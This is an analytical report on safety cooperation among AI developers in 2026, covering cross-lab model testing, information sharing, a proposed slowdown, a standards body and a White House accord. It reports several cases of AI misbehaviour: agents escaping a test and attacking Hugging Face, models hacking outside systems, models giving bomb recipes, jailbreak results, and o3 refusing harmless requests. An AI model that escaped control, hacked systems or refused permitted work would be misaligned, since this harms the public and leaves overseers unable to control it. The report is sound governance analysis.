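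Twelve days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January 2027. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the delay was meant to address safety and security concerns. Unlike the restrictions on Mythos, this delay of at least a month holds up the next model itself. It came two months after OpenAI had resumed training, so the two leading companies each stopped some of their most important work in 2026, but at different times.

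## Which developers work together on safety and which are left out

Anthropic and OpenAI paused separately, but they have cooperated directly on smaller matters, as have some of their rivals. Four of the seven developers compared here (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) exchange safety information with each other. SpaceXAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek have no publicly documented exchanges of this kind with those four or among themselves. None of the known cooperation has required a developer to slow down.

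### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's already released models, and both published the results on August 27. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company used the other's public API, and each relaxed some filters that would have blocked the tests.

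*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. A version of Claude played the users in thousands of simulated conversations, and Claude also scored the results, usually without being told which model it was scoring. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests when their standing instructions encouraged it. They gave recipes for improvised bombs and advice on attacking sporting events, in most cases after a simple request.

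OpenAI's o3 matched or outperformed Anthropic's best public models on most tests, but it refused harmless requests more often, in about 4 percent of the deliberately extreme test conversations compared with less than 1 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Every model except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users. The results for o4-mini are harder to interpret because Bowman and colleagues rate it at least as well aligned as Claude overall in their summary, but place it among the models that did worse on many measures in their detailed findings.

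OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models followed their standing instructions very well when users tried to override them. They were worse than OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On questions designed to elicit made-up facts, Claude refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often and gave more made-up answers.

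Both companies warned against treating the results as a precise ranking, since each knew its own models better than the other's. Their access also differed slightly. OpenAI could read and quote Claude's written reasoning, but Anthropic couldn't use any test that depended on reading the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. This was a real limitation because such reasoning can reveal that a model is planning to deceive its user.

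OpenAI and Anthropic each published unflattering findings about the other, and Anthropic also praised one of OpenAI's models, so the exercise was more than publicity. But neither learned anything about what the other was building. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, after the testing and before the results came out. Testing released models therefore does not shorten the lag that makes secret cheating possible in Fudenberg and Koh's theoretical model.

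OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a second round of testing each other's models. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* revealed the talks in September 2026. The agreement would have been legally binding. According to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* described the negotiations as continuing. But Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relays second-hand coverage that the companies reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. There is no public sign that a second round took place or that a third developer joined.

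Ehsan suggests some obstacles. A company that tests a rival's model learns its weaknesses and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper copy. A company that releases a model despite a rival's written warning also faces greater legal liability. These are guesses, and the promise not to keep data would have partly addressed the copying risk. Still, the two developers with the best governance grades failed to agree on a deal covering only products anyone could already buy.

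OpenAI has since given more access to evaluators that don't compete with it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will get some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, such as source code, training data and versions of models saved during training. Apollo's access includes unreleased models. We would expect this difference from Coe and Vaynman's account of arms control, because a neutral inspector can't use what it sees to overtake the company it inspects.

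### What Frontier Model Forum members tell each other

The widest cooperation is the information-sharing agreement that all six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. It covers three kinds of information, listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

- flaws that could defeat a model's safeguards, such as jailbreaks
- attempts to break into or manipulate models, and who may be behind them
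- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, hacking or acting autonomously

If Anthropic finds a prompt that gets Claude to explain how to make a toxin, it can share the prompt with OpenAI, Google and Meta. They can then check whether the prompt works on their own models and fix those models before criminals discover it. The recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, testing safety and planning how to respond to incidents.

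According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, by February 2026 members had used the agreement to exchange collections of jailbreaks and information about security flaws, and the Forum had drawn on this material to write guidance on requests that could serve either harmless or harmful purposes. In May the Forum credited the exchange with concrete improvements at member companies. It gave no examples or numbers, so outsiders can't tell whether members share their most worrying discoveries or only the routine ones.

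The agreement leaves out much of what a rival would need to trust a promise to slow down. Training methods, computing plans and release dates fall outside the three categories, and the Forum designed the system to protect members' intellectual property. The dangerous capabilities category comes closest to covering what a rival needs, since it includes autonomy. But sharing is voluntary, so a member can say nothing about a model it is keeping secret. The full agreement isn't public, as a commenter points out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so it is unclear whether or how the Forum would enforce it.

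Employees who share more than their company allows may face consequences. AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026) reports that three safety researchers left OpenAI after an investigation into the sharing of its infrastructure details with an outside safety organisation.

The Forum wants to include more companies. In February 2026 it planned a trial with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this. It has not named the companies it has in mind.

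### Joint work against copying

In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were also using the Forum to share information that would help them detect large-scale distillation and identify who was responsible. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Developers often do this with their own models, but the three companies forbid competitors to do it with theirs. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. The exchange was limited because the companies weren't sure what competition law allowed.

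There is a safety argument for cooperating against unauthorised copying. Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, told Congress in June that copying transfers a model's capabilities without its safeguards, though he was speaking mainly about cyberattacks (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). If the copy has open weights, anyone can then misuse it. But US officials estimate that unauthorised copying costs American developers billions of dollars in profit each year, so the companies would probably cooperate against it even if they cared nothing about safety.

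The American government has since made similar, more detailed accusations. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting answers from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024 (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The agencies said copying was the core of these companies' development strategy. As of April, the three American developers had not shown how much of China's progress depended on copying.

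SpaceXAI's Grok is on that list, so the company has the same reason as the others to want the copying to stop. But there is no sign that it takes part in their exchange.

The three leading American companies have also talked about broader safety measures. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in mid-September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He didn't describe Meta or SpaceXAI as part of this work. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind immediately commented.

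### Chinese developers

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China, an industry body with close links to the government. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by simulating attacks, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can and can't do, and support research on the safety of advanced AI. Much of this resembles the White House commitments of 2023, which were also voluntary.

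Both companies have also published safety work that anyone can use. DeepSeek's 2025 paper in *Nature* on its R1 model included a safety evaluation, which rated the model's built-in safety as moderate and similar to GPT-4o's. The same year, Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a set of open-weight models that detect unsafe requests and answers. An American developer could study or adopt this work without an agreement, but there is no public record of Alibaba or DeepSeek exchanging confidential information with any of the five American developers.

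American restrictions make such an exchange difficult. Anthropic blocked Chinese-controlled companies from using Claude in 2025, so Alibaba and DeepSeek couldn't test it through ordinary access the way OpenAI did. American companies can test the Chinese companies' open-weight models without asking permission. The US agencies describe a grey market of intermediaries that Chinese companies use to get around the restrictions. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China's government has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

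Safety cooperation between geopolitical rivals can be dangerous, depending on what they exchange. A list of jailbreaks helps a developer fix its own models, but it also helps an attacker bypass the safeguards on someone else's. Testing whether a model can assist with biological weapons requires expert questions that could guide a weapons programme. Research that makes models follow instructions more reliably also makes them more useful to an army. The Forum considers some of its members' safety material too sensitive to publish. Testing each other's models also makes copying easier, because the tester collects the kind of answers needed to copy a model.

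Other exchanges carry less risk. Developers can warn each other that AI agents have escaped from a test without revealing how to build them, and sharing better methods for checking whether a company has kept a promise gives neither side much of an advantage. Leaving Chinese developers out is also risky, since people all over the world use their open-weight models and a flaw in one can hurt Americans too. These models sometimes help with defence. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used a Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, to contain them, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Elon Musk : les IA les plus avancées cherchent "à échapper à leurs* (2026).

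### The 21 pairs

The table shows documented safety cooperation between each pair of developers. "Open" marks the three developers with more openness and oversight, "closed" marks the three with less, and Meta is in between. "Forum" refers to the information-sharing agreement, "copying" to the exchange about distillation, and "talks" to the work OpenAI described in September 2026.

| | OpenAI (open) | Google DeepMind (open) | Meta (between) | SpaceXAI (closed) | Alibaba (closed) | DeepSeek (closed) |
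|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic (open)** | Model testing, Forum, copying, talks | Forum, copying, talks | Forum | None | None | None |
| **OpenAI (open)** | | Forum, copying, talks | Forum | None | None | None |
| **Google DeepMind (open)** | | | Forum | None | None | None |
| **Meta (between)** | | | | None | None | None |
| **SpaceXAI (closed)** | | | | | None | None |
| **Alibaba (closed)** | | | | | | None |

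The table leaves out pledges that multiple companies signed, such as the Chinese commitments and those made in Seoul, because signing the same document doesn't require companies to interact. It also leaves out commercial deals.

Six of the 21 pairs of developers cooperate on safety. All three pairs of open developers do, and the other three cooperating pairs, which each include Meta, cooperate in fewer ways. None of the nine pairs of an open and a closed developer cooperates, nor does any pair of closed developers. The joint-governance hypothesis predicts roughly this pattern, but other explanations fit it nearly as well.

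### Other explanations for the pattern

Nationality explains much about which developers cooperate on safety. All six cooperating pairs are American, and no pair that includes a Chinese developer cooperates. But one of the five American developers, SpaceXAI, is also left out. The other four all cooperate with one another, and none cooperates with SpaceXAI.

The case for governance therefore depends heavily on SpaceXAI. This is weak evidence, because leaving out one of the five American developers at random would exclude the one with the lowest grade a fifth of the time. SpaceXAI is also unusual in that it was only a few months old when its rivals founded the Forum, and Musk has long quarrelled in public with both Altman and Amodei. It is not known whether SpaceXAI ever applied to join. Basenor's *xAI Joins Open Secure AI Alliance*, a post on a retailer's blog, reports that SpaceXAI has cooperated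 elsewhere, joining Microsoft, Nvidia and about 30 others in July 2026 in a group that develops open tools for AI security.

The six cooperating pairs in the table are exactly the pairs in which both developers are Forum members. This is partly true by definition, because the agreement covers only members. Membership also depends on governance. According to the Longterm Wiki, members must have safety reviews that can delay or suspend a release, and must publicly acknowledge the risks of AI. Good governance may therefore get a company into the Forum, where it meets partners to cooperate with. If so, comparing only companies with the same membership status would hide part of the effect of governance on cooperation.

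Meta exchanges information with all three of the best-governed developers despite an overall grade of D+, so those developers don't require their partners to be as well governed as they are. They may care more about whether a partner has useful information.

Capability is another explanation, especially for the closest cooperation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead the field, so they find new dangers first and have the most to learn from each other. OpenAI may have chosen the other two for its talks in 2026 because of their governance, or simply because they were its strongest competitors.

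Commercial ties match the pattern of safety cooperation less closely. Google owns part of Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI at about 27 percent. These ties may make cooperation easier, but SpaceXAI and Anthropic also do business together and have no known exchange on safety. They announced a partnership in May 2026, according to Finance.ua's *xAI теперь официально становится SpaceXAI*, and in October Musk said that SpaceXAI's Grok Bot would use Claude Opus 5.5 (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*).

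Staff moves between companies also don't reliably distinguish developers that work together from those that don't. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, which may have helped the two companies arrange their tests. But SpaceXAI has similar ties, since Musk co-founded OpenAI and several of SpaceXAI's first researchers had worked there or at Google DeepMind. Researchers move between American and Chinese developers less often, so personal contacts could still explain part of the international divide.

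The evidence fits the similarity hypothesis poorly, since none of the three pairs of closed developers is known to cooperate. But two of those pairs combine SpaceXAI with a Chinese company, and politics might keep them apart however similar their governance was. Only Alibaba and DeepSeek really test the hypothesis, and because both are secretive, they could well be cooperating in private.

### What the cooperation costs

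Almost everything in the table requires little sacrifice from the companies. The 2025 tests took staff time and caused some embarrassment, but did not delay any releases. A company that shares a jailbreak gives up a small advantage in defending its own models and gets its rivals' jailbreaks in return. Sharing evidence of copying protects a company's revenue.

Musk's proposal for mutual testing would require much more of developers. As La Nouvelle Tribune describes it, each company would let competitors test its models before release, particularly for deception and a willingness to help with weapons. If the company didn't fix a problem, the competitors could make it public. The government would step in only if the company ignored serious warnings. At a conference in September, Musk suggested including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, his own company and three or four Chinese ones, but he said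 his rivals had not agreed, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*. He also accepted that nobody could impose such a system on China.

The other developers may have refused SpaceXAI's proposal because they didn't want to expose a new model to competitors, even if they trusted SpaceXAI. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't complete even their own milder agreement. The proposal also shows that a badly governed developer can ask for demanding cooperation, which carries little risk if it expects everyone to refuse.

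Cooperation that requires little sacrifice is weak evidence that a developer would hold back when it mattered. A list of jailbreaks would be as useful to a company that intended to race as to one that intended to pace itself. Warning rivals about a dangerous capability in an unreleased model would be stronger evidence, because the company would also be disclosing how far ahead it was. The Forum's agreement allows members to give such warnings, but outsiders don't know whether any member has.

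## The 2026 attempt to slow development together

In the second half of 2026, several American developers tried to agree on slowing down as a group. The attempt began with their employees, who signed "Pacing the Frontier". It appeared on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the ability to slow down later with a third party's support, not a pause.

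Few employees signed, but many of those who did were senior. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi (2026) compared the signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn and found that about 4 percent of employees had signed. The share was 1.9 percent at Google and DeepMind and about 5.6 percent at the other companies he counted combined. It was much higher among the best-known researchers. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list that day. Of its 1,134 signatories, 267 were anonymous, so some employees may not have felt free to support pacing openly.

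The statement was not binding, since employees can't commit their companies to it. Altman also began to talk about pacing. According to Axios, he said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare for new capabilities.

In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that he put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. On September 11, Altman said that OpenAI was considering a slowdown, preferably with the rest of the industry, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

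### Amodei's three steps

The next day, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a plan for doing so. Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. First, AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a large group of AI agents could behave. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group with similar faults could take control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

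The pacing Amodei described was milder than a pause. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because researchers could learn little about dangerous behavior from the weak models of the time. He argued that researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

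| Step | Who would act | What the September essay committed anyone to |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each company | Anthropic would admit them whatever its rivals did |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democratic countries, with help from their governments | Nothing |
| Global coordination | Democratic and authoritarian governments | Nothing |

Embedded evaluators would check whether a company was keeping its safety promises, report incidents, and assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic would give the evaluators desks, badges, laptops and roughly the same permissions as its own risk assessment teams. He regarded embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh also suggested them as a way to shorten the detection lag.

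Democratic coordination would set common safety standards and limit how fast companies could advance AI without checks. Amodei didn't propose a figure for that limit. Some of this coordination might break competition law, so he thought it would need government support.

Global coordination would involve China. Amodei was much more cautious about this step because he feared that China might promise restraint and then break its word. The United States could then lose its lead in a technology powerful enough to decide which country dominates the world.

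### A circle drawn by political system

Amodei's plan sorts companies by the political system of their country. SpaceXAI, which got an F in the July safety index, could take part in democratic coordination because it is American, while DeepSeek could not, even if it published as much as Anthropic does. Under the joint-governance hypothesis, we would instead expect SpaceXAI to be excluded until it became more open.

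But the plan does use the reasoning behind joint governance. Amodei wanted every frontier developer to admit evaluators, and he asked governments to require it. Such a requirement would make companies that revealed little more transparent and give their rivals better grounds for trusting them. Companies could therefore join the plan without this governance and acquire it under the plan. A democratic government could also enforce the requirement on every company in its country, which may be a good practical reason for starting there.

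The Chinese objection is that the plan would create a club whose members set the rules before China could join. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, which called the proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly and "exclude China from the global AI governance system".

This objection has some force. American companies and their allies would write the common standards without Chinese companies. Amodei also wrote that the United States could pace development without losing its lead. If everyone slowed down equally, China would be agreeing to stay behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) combined talks with China with "holding the line on export controls", so China would have to accept slower progress while the United States continued to restrict China's access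 to chips.

Amodei wrote that the steps don't have to happen in strict order, so talks with China could begin before American companies had settled their standards. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. The hotline would help each side learn about some of the other's accidents sooner, but it wouldn't slow development.

The American government didn't want a slowdown either. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

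### What rival companies promised

Altman replied to the essay the day it appeared. He agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed work. He also pointed to his July proposal for a standards body backed by the US government.

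Of these three, only Altman promised to do anything new. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could choose not to release new capabilities. Withholding them would protect the public from some misuse, but it would not slow development and would make the race harder for outsiders to follow.

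Unlike the others, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, and his company believes each developer should be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

The replies don't closely match the companies' governance grades. SpaceXAI had the worst grade of the five American developers, but its chief executive endorsed the essay without reservations. Hassabis was more guarded, though Google DeepMind had a better grade. Endorsing the essay didn't require the companies to do anything, so their later actions are better evidence than their replies.

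### The planned standards body

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body before Amodei published his essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15. So the essay can't have started this part of their cooperation, though it may have sped it up.

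The three companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They modelled it on FINRA, the body that can expel American brokers from their industry. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, describes three reported tasks:

- setting standards for testing models before release
- setting standards for reporting safety incidents
- certifying outside auditors

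The companies were also considering whether the body should test models itself, according to ETV Bharat. They had approached two former White House officials, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, as possible leaders. The US government has its own centre for testing AI models, but people in the industry worry that it lacks the money and expertise to examine the most advanced ones.

Common tests and certified auditors would help Anthropic and OpenAI apply the clauses about rivals in their safety policies. But none of the reported tasks includes limiting how fast a company develops AI.

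Unlike FINRA, the body would have neither compulsory membership nor a federal supervisor. The AI companies first wanted federal oversight, but they decided to go ahead alone after a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the Trump administration. Stan reports that the companies haven't set out any enforcement powers. A company that failed a test might leave.

In late September, the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. By early December, there was no reliable sign that they had launched it or invited a fourth developer to join.

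### The White House accord

On September 29, a larger group signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after Trump's preferred term for AI. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI and also develops models. Each company agreed to create "four layers of controls and audits".

| Layer | What each company should do |
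|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure they don't hack into other systems |
| Internal team | Check that those controls work and that somebody fixes any problems |
| External auditor or evaluator | Have an independent outsider assess whether the controls work |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive reports from both teams and make sure that problems get fixed |

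Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it carries no legal penalties (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also describes it as voluntary. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law "over time", according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

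Each company chooses its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't create a common auditor or a single way of testing models. Two companies could therefore both pass an audit even if one faced much harder tests, so a rival would learn little from the result. The audits are still stricter than the self-assessment in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, but the accord, like that programme, has no penalties.

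The layers also depend on managers taking warnings seriously. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team can find a problem but lack the power to make anyone fix it. Under the accord, such a team could take the problem to independent directors. This is better than reporting only to management, provided the directors are willing to overrule the chief executive.

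Directors may find this hardest at Meta and SpaceXAI, where Zuckerberg and Musk have so much power that a director who stopped a major project could lose their seat.

On December 3, officials met with the six companies to set dates for some of these measures. CNA (2026) gives the dates from the White House's statement.

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| By December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for internal controls |
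| By January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

Outsiders can at least use these dates to see whether a company is late. The wording on the board review is weaker than the rest, because the companies only "will aim to" hold it by the end of January. The White House also did not announce what would happen to a company that missed a date.

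None of the four layers requires a company to slow down, so a developer could meet every deadline while training as fast as it liked, as long as its controls worked. Although the accord came out of a debate about speed, it is an agreement about internal oversight and accountability.

### A narrow plan and a wide accord

The planned standards body has half as many members as the accord, and it would ask more of them.

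| | Standards body | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | The same three, with Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI |
| Standards | Common standards for testing and incident reports | Each company's own controls, with regular meetings on best practice |
| Auditors | Certified by the body | Chosen by each company |
| Penalties | Not yet decided | None |
| Limits on speed | None reported | None |
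| Status in early December 2026 | Planned | Signed, with the first deadlines on December 31 |

This seems at first to fit the joint-governance hypothesis, because the three developers with the best governance grades planned a demanding agreement among themselves and accepted a weaker one when Meta and SpaceXAI were included.

But wide agreements are often shallow for the simpler reason that everyone has to accept them. Suppose that three companies would accept rules with a strictness of up to 7, and three others would accept no more than 2. All six could agree only on a strictness of 2 or less, while the first three could agree on 7 among themselves. This happens whatever makes the others reluctant. They might have weak boards, but they might also be behind in the race or sell products that the rules would affect more.

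Zuckerberg's case suggests that reluctance to coordinate is different from poor governance. If we take him and Musk at their word, Meta was more reluctant than Musk's company, even though it is better governed. Zuckerberg had rejected industry-wide coordination about two weeks earlier, yet he signed the accord. Its text begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is very close to Meta's position. Musk's proposal for mutual testing was much more demanding than anything in the accord.

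The two explanations also predict different conduct. If wide agreements are shallow only because everyone has to accept the text, Anthropic should continue to do more than the accord requires. If the joint governance explanation is right, Anthropic should be less willing to hold back when it has badly governed rivals, since it can't trust them to do the same. Two weeks after the accord, Anthropic gave outside evaluators far more access than the accord requires, although SpaceXAI had made no comparable promise. This favours the simpler explanation only slightly, because giving evaluators access does little to reduce Anthropic's lead.

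Other agreements from the same months fit both patterns less well. In November, six countries and ten AI companies backed the Paris call for AI safety and security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that the companies promised to allow some independent testing, warn others early about dangers and shut systems down when things go wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI signed, as did Mistral, which had ranked last in the July safety index. Google and Meta did not. Governance does not easily explain Google's absence, since the two developers most like it had signed. The call is also wider than the White House accord and, at least on paper, commits companies to more, including shutting systems down. It is unclear who would enforce it.

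A small group can also agree on a text that demands little. On December 4, the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published ten principles for responsible AI after confidential talks convened by King Charles III. Representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic attended the launch, and technology companies had helped draft the principles along with academics and people from government, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). The principles require AI to be "safe, honest and transparent by design", a rule so general that a company would find it hard to break. At the launch, Hassabis said that researchers needed time to get the science right, but he did not announce that Google would take more time.

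The accord may be more useful as a test of whether governance affects cooperation than as an agreement. SpaceXAI had no clear body that could check its decisions, and it has now agreed to create an internal team, hire an auditor and appoint a board committee within a few months. Its country, owner and market would stay the same. If the three leading developers then began to share safety information with SpaceXAI or let it join their standards body, that would be some of the best evidence yet that governance affects cooperation. The test would be sound only if the new auditor had real access. Regular meetings under the accord might also improve relations between the companies, regardless of the changes in SpaceXAI's governance.

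### Evaluators inside the companies

The clearest result of Amodei's essay so far is that outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic. By October 15, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They couldn't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

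Anthropic and METR also had to decide who controls what METR publishes. Reuters had reported that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over evaluators' publications because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Under the final terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Rivals would then at least know that Anthropic was withholding something METR considered important.

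Other evaluators get less freedom. Anthropic is developing three levels of access.

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to level 2 |

METR is at the third level. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is at the first. It is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August Risk Report on chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic has said it might give SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after that review. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, on testing.

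Anthropic chooses its own evaluators and sets their terms, so it could in principle replace a critical one. Critics raise the same concern about OpenAI, which has made agreements with four outside groups, including METR. A standards body that certified evaluators would reduce this problem, especially if it also assigned them to companies. Having METR inside both leading developers could also help, because METR could compare their safety practices and report on both without passing either company's methods to the other.

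Both companies promised to admit evaluators whatever their rivals did. Anthropic made its promise before knowing how anyone would reply, and Altman didn't make OpenAI's depend on what Google, Meta or SpaceXAI did. That fits the own-governance hypothesis better than the joint-governance one, though the speed of Altman's reply suggests that Anthropic's example mattered too. Amodei calls this kind of influence a "race to the top". In his November essay, he says he has asked recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies then become more interested in adopting the practices. His evidence is his own experience at Anthropic, so we don't know how often this works.

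### The pace after September

The industry didn't slow down as measured by releases, which outsiders can count more easily than they can measure progress inside a company. Hassabis said in September that Amodei's direction was correct, but Google released four models in the seven weeks up to November 18, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28 over safety concerns, then announced many products the next day, including a personal assistant. Basu reports that the new products were meant to make AI more persistent, capable and independent.

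Release counts are a poor measure of pacing, however. A company can release several models from one round of training, or release small improvements often while its most important project moves slowly. It can also keep its strongest model private and use it to speed up research. Amodei wanted to slow the growth of capabilities, so a better measure would be how much more capable the best internal models became each month.

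METR's assessment of Anthropic comes closest to that. It found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR finished the assessment at the end of October, so it doesn't reflect anything Anthropic did later. Nobody has published a similar measurement for the other companies. If Google's models were improving at the same speed as in the summer, its frequent releases wouldn't show that it had sped up. They would show only that it hadn't slowed down, although Hassabis's words seemed to imply that it had.

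Critics accused Anthropic of doing the opposite of what its chief executive recommended. On November 18, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement accusing Anthropic of racing towards superintelligence and weakening its safety commitments while presenting itself as responsible. More than 1,000 people have since signed it, including Nobel laureates. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* adds that Anthropic had told investors that its faster development was "strengthening our leadership position". The organisation led the campaign, so it isn't a neutral judge. But the remark is awkward for Anthropic, which was presenting speed to investors as an advantage while asking everyone to slow down.

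At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it would postpone pre-training its next model. This was its first public delay to the model itself since Amodei's September essay. The announcement came less than two weeks after the last of Google's four releases, and Anthropic didn't make the delay conditional on Google or anyone else stopping.

| Developer | Response to the call for a slowdown | Conduct from mid-September to early December 2026 |
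|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Made the call | Admitted METR, delayed pre-training |
| OpenAI | Agreed and promised to admit evaluators | Made agreements with evaluators, paused training, delayed a model |
| Google DeepMind | Agreed with the direction | Helped to plan the standards body, released four models |
| Meta | Rejected industry-wide coordination | Signed the accord |
| SpaceXAI | Agreed | Signed the accord |

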